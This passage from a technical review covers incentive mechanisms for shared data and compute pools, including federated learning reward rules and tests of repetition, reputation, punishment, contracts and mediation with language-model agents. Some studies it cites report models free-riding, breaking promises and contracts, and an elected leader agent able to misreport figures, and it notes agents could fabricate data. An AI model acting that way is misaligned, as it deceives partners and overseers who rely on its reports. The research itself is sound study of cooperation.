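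Other objectives change the result. A single hospital that cared only about the group's total burden would collect all 500 records itself. This would minimize the total, but that hospital would bear a burden of 5.2 and each of the others 0.2. If all 25 cared only about the worst-off hospital, they could sustain 20 records each. They could also get stuck at any other equal number from 4 upwards, because a hospital that collected more would become the worst off.

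### Giving better models to larger contributors

The simplest way to get self-interested hospitals to contribute enough data is to set a minimum. The operator shares the pooled data only with hospitals that submit at least 20 records. A hospital that complies has a burden of 0.4, while one that refuses works alone and has a burden of 2. Chen and colleagues show that this rule achieves the group's best outcome if nobody can submit fake records.

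Karimireddy and colleagues propose a graded version, which they call *accuracy shaping*. An agent that contributes no more data than it would have collected alone receives only the model it could have trained on its own data. Each additional record earns an improvement in accuracy worth slightly more than the cost of collecting the record, until the agent has earned the full model. The operator withholds accuracy only from agents that contribute too little, and in equilibrium every agent contributes enough to receive the full model.

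The rule is designed to collect as much data as possible, which may not be what the members want. It would lead each of the 25 hospitals to collect about 198 records, almost ten times the number that is best for the group. The error would fall to 0.02, but each hospital's burden would be 2, the same as if it had never joined. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because the gains go to the people who use the model, such as passengers in self-driving cars. If the members alone benefit, a minimum of 20 records serves them far better.

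Both rules need an estimate of what a record costs and treat all records as equally valuable. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of equal value in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*. They value a dataset by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the members don't have to agree on a common test. They then compute each member's *Shapley value*, the average value its data adds over all the orders in which the members could join.

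In their example, one party's data is worth 7 on its own, another's is worth 5, and the two datasets together are worth 8. The first party adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The second adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3. If the first party receives the full model, worth 8, a proportional reward for the second is 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it would have by staying out.

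Sim and colleagues correct this by raising the ratio of Shapley values to a power ρ between 0 and 1, which makes the second party's reward 8 × (3/5)^ρ. With ρ at 0.92 it receives about 5, just enough to stay, and with ρ at 0.5 it receives 6.2. At ρ = 0, both parties get the full model regardless of what they contributed. The operator weakens a party's model by adding noise to the other parties' data before training.

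Another proposal, *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025), keeps this framework but measures contributions in relative terms instead of absolute ones.

Making a weaker copy of the model takes as many resources as making a good one, so giving the second party a copy worth 4.8 instead of 8 saves nothing. Doing so makes sense only if the prospect of a better model leads parties to collect more data. Sim and colleagues take the datasets as given and assume the parties are honest, so their experiments on house prices and diabetes data cannot show whether this happens.

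### Agreements that no member wants to break

Many members only need a model that is accurate enough. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent an accuracy target and defines two kinds of agreement. An agreement is *stable* if no agent could contribute less and still reach its target, and *envy-free* if no agent could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still reach its target.

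An envy-free agreement always exists, because all agents can contribute the same amount, but a stable one may not. Suppose three agents sit in a circle, and each reaches its target if either it or the agent on its left supplies a record. At least two must contribute for all three to succeed. Whichever two contribute, one sits to the right of the other and can stop. When it stops, the agent on its right has to start, which lets another agent stop, and so on round the circle.

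A stable agreement can also require the group to collect more data than necessary. In a group of k agents where one hub agent's data overlaps with everyone else's, the plan that needs the fewest records has the hub collect roughly √k records for all of them. But the hub easily reaches its own target once others contribute, so it won't collect that many in a stable agreement, and the others have to collect roughly k records between them. With 100 agents, the group would collect on the order of 100 records instead of 10.

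Blum and colleagues tested how much agents could reduce the data they contributed under *federated averaging*, the usual training method, which combines the members' updates into one model. They divided a set of handwritten characters among four simulated agents, each of which needed 70% accuracy. An agent that used only a quarter of its data still reached the target in 94% of runs. Under a method that requires less of agents once they reach their targets, it did so in 45%. The second method leaves less room for free-riding because the other agents supply less data for a defector to exploit.

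In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice and Bob both need to learn about two types of case, and each mostly sees a different type. If each labels one record, they will probably cover both types. If Alice stops labelling, Bob has to continue until he finds the type she mostly sees, which takes 50 records on average when that type makes up 2% of his records. This outcome is wasteful, but it is an equilibrium because neither can reduce their own work by acting alone. Paying for data can remove this problem.

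Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner decide how much data each agent should collect and reimburse it for exactly what the records cost. An agent has no reason to lie about the kind of data it holds, because a larger assignment leaves it no worse off. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally hard, but their method finds one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The planner needs funding and has to know the true cost of a record.

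### Making fabricated data unprofitable

Requiring at least 20 records doesn't help if a hospital can invent 20 records, receive everyone else's data and ignore its own fake records when it makes its estimate. Simple checks may not catch this, because the hospital could collect two real records and generate eighteen more that resemble them.

Chen and colleagues designed a mechanism that makes this unprofitable without having to prove that anyone cheated. With 25 hospitals, it works as follows for each one:

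1. The hospital submits its records.
2. The operator picks 20 records at random from the other hospitals' submissions and passes them on unchanged.
3. The operator compares the average of those 20 with the average of the hospital's own submission.
4. The operator adds noise to the rest of the others' records before passing them on. The further apart the two averages are, the more noise it adds.

Eighteen records generated from two real ones contain no new information, so their average is likely to be about as far off as the average of the original two. The hospital would then tend to get noisier data back. If the others collect 20 records each and report them honestly, a hospital does best by doing the same.

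Honest hospitals also receive some noise, because their averages differ by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the total burden is still at most twice the minimum. This limits it to 20 for the 25 hospitals, compared with 26 in the plain pool, and to 40 for 100 hospitals, compared with 101. If members must use the operator's estimate and cannot rework the data themselves, a variant can bring the total burden as close to the minimum as the operator chooses.

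The proof assumes that all members draw records from the same population. A hospital with unusual patients would appear to have fabricated its data and would receive noisier data in return, even though its records might be the most useful in the pool. The mechanism is also designed for estimating averages, whereas in federated learning the operator sees only model updates.

Recent work still leaves this gap. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) lets members choose how much data to contribute to an ordinary training run, but does not model the quality of individual records. A reward based on quantity encourages members to pad their datasets. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines how evaluation and audit rules can reward members for gaming a metric, and proposes indices to measure the strength of this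 incentive.

### Members who would do better alone

So far, more data has always helped every member. When members' populations differ, a shared model has less random error than a local one but fits each member less well. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate which groups of members would stay together. In their example, a member that trains alone on n records has an expected error of 10/n, and the members' true averages vary with a variance of 1. Three members, A, B and C, can pool their data or not:

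| Records held by A, B and C | Errors if all train alone | Errors if only A and B pool | Errors if all three pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |

When members hold equal amounts of data, they all gain by pooling if each has fewer than 10 records (such as 5) and all lose if each has more (such as 25). This threshold is the noise in the records divided by the variance between members. In the bottom row, C leaves because staying would raise its error from 0.40 to 0.41. A and B prefer the pool without C because its data pulled the shared model away from them. C would accept a pool with just one of them, which would cut its error to 0.39. But that partner would have an error of 1.72 and would rather pool with the other small member.

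*Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a pool in which each member can gain only from members with more data. The largest member has no reason to join, so the second largest has none either, and so on down to the smallest. This doesn't happen to A and B, because small members can help each other. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), a follow-up by Donahue and Kleinberg, shows that when every member is below the dividing line, the full group is stable and no other arrangement has a lower total error.

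The operator can often keep members from leaving by giving each its own mix of the available models. Donahue and Kleinberg consider three members with 30 records each and one with 300. If each member can blend its own model with a single shared one, no member gains by leaving on its own, but the three small members would do slightly better as a separate group. If each can choose how much weight to put on every other member's model, all four do best in the full group. Members may still be tempted to collect less data, which the analysis doesn't address because it treats each member's data as fixed.

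Experiments with image classifiers also show that a badly matched pool can produce a less accurate model than members could train alone. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025), a single shared model scored 28.9% on a standard image test, compared with 58.5% for models that members trained alone. A method that let members collaborate only with suitable partners reached 63.9%.

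Agents sometimes do better without a pool. In the main simulations of *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), total welfare was highest in three of five runs when every member worked alone. When members split the surplus equally, three of the five runs had no stable grouping, and members kept moving between groups. The study's own rule for dividing the surplus produced a stable and optimal grouping in all five runs.

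### Training for the worst-served member

Federated averaging usually weights members by how much data they hold, so the shared model best fits those with the most data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, propose instead to minimise the highest loss (the model's measure of error) of any member or group of members. Training for the worst-off in this way can drive members away.

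Suppose hospital A has 20 records and hospital B has 5. Individual records have a variance of 100, and the two hospitals' true averages differ by 4. The shared estimate is a weighted average of A's and B's own averages, and the training rule determines the weights:

| Arrangement | Weight on A's average | A's expected error | B's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | – | 5.0 | 20.0 |
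| Weight by number of records | 0.80 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| Slightly more weight on B | 0.76 | 5.0 (just below) | 13.3 |
| Minimise the highest error | 0.50 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| A separate mix for each hospital | 0.88 for A, 0.49 for B | 4.4 | 10.2 |

Weighting by records helps both hospitals, but it helps B much less than it could. Minimising the highest error would cut B's error to 10.3 if A stayed, but it would double A's. If A is self-interested, it leaves, and B ends up with an error of 20. An operator who wants to help B and can offer only one model should stop at a weight of about 0.76, where A still has a reason to stay. If the operator can give each hospital its own mix, both do better than under any of the shared models.

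Results from real data show the same risk. Mohri and colleagues trained models on US census records, treating people with and without doctorates as two groups:

| Training data or rule | Accuracy for people with doctorates | Accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| That group's own data | 73.6% | 82.3% |
| All the data, ordinary average | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| Minimise the highest loss | 71.5% | 80.2% |

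The agnostic method raised accuracy for the smaller group by about two points and lowered it about as much for the larger group. Both groups did better with their own models. If they had been two firms free to leave, the worst-off objective would not have been enough to keep the smaller one and would have given the larger one a reason to leave. The losses were smaller in another test, on images of clothing, where accuracy on the hardest class rose from 71.2% to 74.5% and overall accuracy also rose slightly.

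A softer rule lets the operator choose how far to go. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, introduce q-FFL, which minimises

the sum over members of p × F^(q+1)/(q + 1),

where F is a member's loss and p its usual weight. At q = 0 this is the ordinary average. As q rises, members with high losses count for more, and with a large enough q the rule becomes the agnostic method. Li and colleagues compared q = 0 with a value of q tuned to each dataset:

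| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-served 10% of devices | Best-served 10% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Tweets | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The worst-served devices gained up to 27 points, while the best-served lost at most about 4. On the census data, q-FFL raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.9% to 74.1% and lowered it by 0.6 points for everyone else. Moderate values of q therefore seem a safer starting point than optimizing only for the worst-off member. To set q, the operator should compare each member's result with what it could achieve alone, because some members may leave even when the average is good.

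The operator also has to decide who counts as a member. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) applies the worst-off objective to groups of devices, because a single phone may hold only a few hundred examples, too few to estimate its loss reliably. A device with a high loss gets no special protection if its group's loss is low. Procaccia and colleagues point out that both the agnostic method and q-FFL assume truthful reports. A member that exaggerated its loss could pull the shared model towards its own data.

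### Evidence from working federations and language-model agents

Organisations do pool data. Blum and colleagues mention a schizophrenia project involving more than 100 agencies. But the support for the reward rules comes from proofs, simulations and public datasets that researchers divided among imaginary members. In their experiment, Blum and colleagues cut an agent's contribution themselves and checked whether the agent still reached its target. This shows that members could free-ride, but not how many would. Contracts, professional norms and an interest in the result may lead real hospitals to contribute more than the theory predicts.

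The theory assumes that an agent stops collecting data when another record is no longer worth the effort to it, but language-model agents may not behave this way. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about the same amount whatever was at stake, so similar agents might fill a plain pool well beyond the predicted level. However, those models contributed numbers in a game, which they could not fake. An agent asked for data can make up plausible records with far less effort than it takes to collect real ones, and such games cannot show how often agents would do so.

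The operator of a working pool can test whether a member has an incentive to free-ride or leave. To check for free-riding, it can retrain the model with only a quarter of that member's data and see whether the member still reaches its target. To check whether the member would gain by leaving, it can train a model on that member's data alone. Both tests need the member's cooperation if its records never leave its own servers, so the operator should write them into the agreement before anyone joins.

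## Adding repetition, reputation, sanctions and contracts

Quotas, credits and graded models control what the operator hands out. An operator can also leave each round's payoffs unchanged and give agents something to lose later, such as their partners' cooperation, a good record or the benefits of a contract. This can make contributing worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its own hours. But these approaches require stable identities, reliable records or someone with the power to enforce a decision, and many pools lack them.

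### Stopping for good after a defection

Suppose the five agents with 10 GPU-hours each play repeatedly, with probability p of another round after the current one. In every round, c of the agents contribute everything until one of them defects, after which all c stop contributing for good. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. The remaining agents free-ride throughout.

Each cooperator receives 5c hours a round. One that keeps its 10 hours gains 5 in that round, but from then on it gets only 10 a round, which is 5c − 10 less than before. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so defecting does not pay if

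(5c − 10) × p/(1 − p) ≥ 5, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(c − 1).

Five cooperators need a p of at least 0.25, four need at least one third, and three need at least one half. Two cannot sustain cooperation, because each would end with 10 hours, the same as without the pool. In general, c cooperators with a marginal return of m need p ≥ (1 − m)/(m × (c − 1)). At m = 0.3, five cooperators need a p of at least about 0.58, and three cannot sustain cooperation at any p.

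These thresholds are low, since at p = 0.25 the agents play only 1.33 rounds on average. The free-riders don't weaken the arrangement as long as the cooperators respond only to one another. Four agents with a grim trigger can then keep giving 10 hours each, whereas agents that match the whole group's average gradually give less if the group includes even one free-rider.

Accidents are a greater danger. If each of five cooperators misses 2% of rounds because of a lost connection, the first miss comes after about ten rounds on average, and the pool then stays empty. Under a milder rule, the agents stop contributing for one round and then start again. A defector then gains 5 hours and loses 15 in the next round, if there is one, so with five agents the required probability of another round, p, rises only from one quarter to one third. Four agents need a p of one half, and three can no longer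 sustain cooperation.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so self-interested agents defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play standard games and told them how many rounds there would be. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

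The threat also has no effect on an agent that does not respond to what others do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6% and 0.3%, close to a grim trigger. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could only lose by cooperating with it. Comparisons between models are rough because the largest ones played only scripted opponents, once in each setting. An operator can at least avoid the last-round problem by not announcing when a pool will close.

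### Records that follow an agent to new partners

In a large pool, an agent may seldom meet the same partners twice, but it still has something to lose by defecting if new partners can see its record. Suppose agents regroup every round, and each new group of five contributes only if none of its members has a defection on record. After a recorded defection, an agent gets 10 hours a round instead of 25, as under the grim trigger, and the threshold for p is again 0.25. If half of all defections go unrecorded, the threshold rises to 0.4.

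The record has to show who contributed, who else was in the group, and how those agents had behaved before. Without this context, an agent that withholds its compute hours because a known defector has joined its group would look like a defector to later partners.

Language models respond to reputation. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 61.9 with counterparts of good reputation and 41.5 with those of bad reputation. How the counterpart played made much more difference, with averages of 91.2 for generous counterparts and 17.7 for extortionate ones.

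Reputation works best when agents can refuse a bad partner. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an earlier system, RepuNet, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% once agents could cut their links to defectors. Members of a shared pool usually cannot cut off a defector. A contributor to a jointly trained model cannot stop a free-rider from using it, however bad the free-rider's record is, so the operator has to make access depend on that record, for instance by suspending an account.

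As under a credit system, an agent can escape a bad record by opening a new account. Starting every new account with a bad record would prevent this, but honest newcomers would then have to contribute for a while before getting anything back. Tying records to the paying customer, as with quotas, solves most of the problem.

### Who pays to punish

When contributors stop contributing, they punish the whole group. A sanction can single out the free-rider, but somebody has to bear its cost.

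Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish low contributors. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), participants played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. After seeing the contributions, participants could spend money to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions fell towards zero over the rounds without this option but stayed much higher with it, and they rose close to the maximum in groups that stayed together. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), they reshuffled the groups so that no two people met twice, and each unit spent on punishment cost its target three. People still punished low contributors, even though any improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit strangers.

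A self-interested agent would not punish defectors at its own expense, because it benefits from better behaviour whoever does the punishing. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models punishers that contribute and then give up some of their own payoff to impose a larger fine on every defector in their group. An agent that contributes but never punishes does better than a punisher whenever the group includes a defector. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. If users copy whichever agents earn most, punishers become rarer and defecting becomes profitable again.

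Fehr and Schmidt explained the human results with inequity aversion. In their account, cooperation requires enough members who dislike being behind a free-rider so much that they will give up some of their own payoff to reduce the free-rider's. Suppose the five-agent pool has one self-interested agent and four inequity-averse ones, and each hour spent on punishment takes three hours from the target. If the self-interested agent gives nothing while the others give 10 hours each, it has 30 hours and they each have 20. If each of the four then spends about 0.9 hours punishing it, all five end with about 19.1. The self-interested agent would have had 25 by contributing, so it contributes, and nobody has to punish.

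This works only if the four would really carry out the threat. An agent that spends an hour less on punishment is an hour richer. But the free-rider is now 2 hours ahead of it, and it is itself an hour ahead of the three agents that paid in full. With an envy weight of a and a guilt weight of b, it therefore pays its share if

2a + 3b ≥ 4.

An envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.7 are enough to sustain contributions when punishment is possible. Without punishment, no weights that the model allows could sustain contributions in this pool if even one agent free-rides.

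The number of punishers matters a great deal. If only two of the four contributors will punish, no weights are high enough to make them do so at this rate. Each hour a punisher spends brings it closer to the free-rider but puts it further behind the two contributors that did not punish, so its total envy stays the same.

Agents with other objectives would not punish in a single round. An altruist would not spend one hour to destroy three, because that lowers the total by four. An agent that cares about the lowest payoff is already one of the poorest, and punishing would only make it poorer. Either might punish if it expected enough extra contributions later. So inequity-averse agents, which are the easiest for a free-rider to discourage in a plain pool, become the most useful when they can punish.

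### Language models with the power to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose whether to live under sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its institution's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 and was then split equally among the members. In the sanctioning institution, members had another 20 tokens with which to reward or punish one another. A token spent on a reward gave its target one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. The design follows a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach found that people gradually moved to the sanctioning institution:

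| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The o1 models did worst. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, often with the explanation that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. o1-preview did so 51% of the time in its single run. Not all reasoning models behaved this way, though. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning institution, never free-rode, and kept giving about half its tokens.

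The models that cooperated did so with rewards, whereas people relied more on punishment. Rewards, like punishment, can make contributing worthwhile, but someone has to keep giving them for as long as cooperation lasts, while a threat of punishment uses no resources as long as everyone complies.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models mostly free-rode, whether they reasoned or not. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in single-round dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. In the river-cleaning game of Guo and colleagues, the even newer GPT-6 Sol also drifted towards free-riding, while teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the river clean.

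Other tests of peer punishment among models have had mixed results. Teo found no gain from punishment at any size of Qwen 2.5. The agents tended to punish high contributors, and being punished in one round had almost no effect on whom they punished in the next. Teo regards this as a secondary result that needs replication. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a case in which early punishment raised contributions, which stayed higher without further punishment.

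Models do not seem to propose peer punishment unprompted. In the 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026) in which agents deliberated about rules for their group, they often proposed penalties, but always ones that the system or an overseer would impose. They never proposed that agents punish one another at a loss to themselves. Central enforcement seems sensible, given how unreliably models have used peer punishment. An operator that can verify contributions can impose the fine, and any fine above 5 hours for withholding 10 hours makes contributing the better choice in the five-agent pool.

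### Contracts, mediators and agents that refuse to join

A *contract* binds the agents that sign it to transfers that depend on what they do. Suppose each signatory that keeps its 10 hours must give 6 hours to the other signatories. It would gain 5 hours by keeping them and lose 6 through the transfer, so every signatory contributes, whatever the others do.

Getting agents to sign is difficult. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, each agent gets 25 hours by signing and 10 by refusing, but one agent that always refuses leaves everybody with 10. The designer could instead require only three signatures. Any equilibrium with a contract then has exactly three signatories, who get 15 hours each, while the two outsiders get 25. An outsider that signed would drop to 20, and a signatory that withdrew would void the contract and drop to 10. A lower threshold therefore protects the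 pool against an agent that always refuses, but gives a worse result than requiring every signature when all the agents are sensible.

In *mediation*, agents can delegate their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. For example, the mediator might plan to contribute everyone's hours if all five agents delegate and none otherwise, so no agent gains by staying out. The number of delegations the plan requires has the same effect as the number of signatures a contract requires.

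Contracts can also include transfers unrelated to contributions, which a proposer can use to take nearly all the gains. If a contract requires all five agents to contribute their 10 hours and the other four to give the proposer 14 hours each, those four end with 11 hours each and the proposer with 81. The four are still better off than if nobody contributed, since each would then have only 10.

Language models sometimes sign such agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares. Entering a square requires a chip of its colour, so a player may need chips from the other. Without contracts, players could only promise to supply chips for each other's later moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke about 1% of those promises, and Qwen3-30B broke 94%.

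Binding contracts listing which squares each player would pay for raised the six models' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, these contracts raised that player's reward by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's. Contracts about points were much less even, with only one player receiving any points from the other on 39% of the same boards.

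The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as data that a program could execute, and 46% with a contract in the form of a conversation that another model had to interpret. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the conversational kind made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

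### Four mechanisms, four games and six models

Tewolde and colleagues test repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in the same experiment. They prove that each can support full cooperation among self-interested agents in equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so the experiment measures whether models reach the better outcome.

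The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other; and a three-player public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5, the same as the GPU pool. With repetition, the chance of another round was 80%, well above the 50% that three players need to sustain cooperation. Agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and a vote decided which one to use.

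Every model played every combination of the others, with three repeats. A score of 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection for payoff, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. The table gives the results over all four games:

| Mechanism | Average score | Average after selection | Average of the lowest-scoring model |
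|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – | 0.20 |
| Reputation, with the records of its past partners too | 0.23 | – | 0.09 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation fell by almost half when agents met new partners each round instead of the same ones, even though they could see their new partners' records. It fell further when they were also given information about their partners' past partners, which should have helped them distinguish punishment from free-riding.

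The models handled reputation badly. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all except the Gemini models free-rode in the public goods game or undercut in the Traveler's Dilemma at least half the time. In later rounds, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

Selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when there was no mechanism to support cooperation. When repetition, mediation or contracts were added, selection favoured models that used the mechanism well, and cooperation became nearly complete. Users who copy successful agents can therefore ruin a pool that has no such mechanism, as they did in simulations by Willis and colleagues, but they may strengthen one whose mechanism already makes cooperation advantageous.

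The last column ranks the mechanisms differently. The lowest model score was highest under repetition and much lower under mediation. Both scores came from GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate and sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. Scores also varied widely under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, averaged 0.56. An operator who looks only at the average would miss how much some agents gain at others' expense.

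### A market where mechanisms take effort

Contracts did worse when agents had to negotiate one for every deal. Ng and Shen built a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each told to care only about its own gain. Every agent made one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter, and it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Scripted cheats joined in stages until they made up almost half the market. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned the following on average:

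| Mechanism | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose partners, with public reputation scores | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None, apart from messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores alone | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Agents completed 2,717 trades when contracts were available and 12,563 when they could only send messages. They turned down many contracts or let them lapse, and one side broke 21% of those that came due. Reputation scores helped only when agents could also choose their partners.

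Each mechanism was run only once, so the order of adjacent mechanisms in the ranking means little. The gap between mediation and paid punishment is much larger, but the set-up explains part of it, because agents could delegate a trade for free and had to pay to punish. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes comparisons of mechanisms more broadly for mostly leaving out the mechanisms' own costs. A real mediator, for example, needs software, staff and the agents' trust.

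Mediation also spread the gains less evenly than automatic fines did. On the Gini index, where 0 means that all agents gain the same, mediation scored 0.22 and automatic fines 0.07. The fines yielded 17% less in total than mediation, but an operator who prioritizes the worst-off agent might accept that loss.

### Laws and leaders in a shared lake

In the studies described so far, the designer chose the mechanism, even where agents could propose its terms. Rehm let the agents in a GovSim lake write laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each law on a copy of the lake, the five agents voted, and any law that won a majority applied automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

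When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government. With 40 groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance after allowing for Rehm's six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five, self-government saved only one group in 40.

In that situation, a group without savings must lose a member or starve. Across all conditions, 17% of proposals were bills to expel a named agent, but only 1.6% of those bills passed. Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote in several versions. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would expel at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Voters who saw the full program made much the same distinction, so a group may adopt a harsh rule mainly because nobody can yet tell whom it will harm.

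Two changes each raised the number of successful groups from one to 11 out of 40: letting the agents reason at length, and giving them a common treasury that started with 100 units. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning did so by reducing their membership, whereas ten of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members because the agents voted to share the reserve. Rehm's measure counts a group as successful if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone, so the two changes score equally despite very different outcomes for the worst-off agent.

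Leaders can help a group cooperate even when they can't force the other agents to comply. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Before each harvest, candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner led the discussion, but every agent still chose its own catch. Across several strong models, elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%.

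Some of that gain may come from the candidates' dispositions. Groups without leaders consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas candidates ranged from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose those that sought to maximise the group's reward. Elections therefore changed the group's composition as well as its institutions. Only the elected leader saw the true catch figures after each harvest, and it could misreport them. An operator can prevent this by publishing the figures itself.

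### What each mechanism demands of the operator

| Mechanism | What the operator has to provide | Likely effect on the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Stable membership, visible contributions, no announced end | Contributors stay behind free-riders, and everyone loses if cooperation stops |
| Reputation | Lasting identities, accurate records, a way to refuse access | An agent that failed by accident, or had little to give, may be shut out |
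| Punishment by peers | Verified contributions and a way to deduct hours | Punishers pay, and models may punish contributors |
| Fines by the operator | Verified contributions and authority over every agent | Even treatment, but a fixed fine hurts a poor agent most |
| Contracts | Enforceable payments and proof of breach | Depends on bargaining skill and on what agents may trade |
| Mediation | Control over delegated hours and a plan that agents trust | Equal shares among agents that delegate, little help for those that fail to |
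| Laws that agents vote on | A ballot, a checker and software that applies the laws | A majority can support a weak member or expel it |

Repetition requires the least work from the operator and suits agents that run for months under the same accounts. It can sustain cooperation in the five-agent pool with up to two permanent free-riders if p is at least one half. Agents that exist for a single task have no future rounds, so they need a mediator, a contract or a fine that takes effect at once. Peer punishment is the hardest to justify for language models, because an operator that can verify contributions well enough to support it can also impose the penalties itself.

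None of these mechanisms guarantees the weakest agent anything by design. An operator can add a guarantee by capping the payments a contract may demand, delegating by default for agents that do not respond, or keeping a reserve that agents in difficulty can draw on. The operator should add it before the pool comes under strain, because Rehm's agents shared a reserve that already existed but rarely managed to build one in time. Even then, a contract or a mediator's plan covers only the situations its designers foresaw, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues argue that the outcome in other situations depends on the agents' own objectives.

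## Choosing the objectives of agents under one's own control

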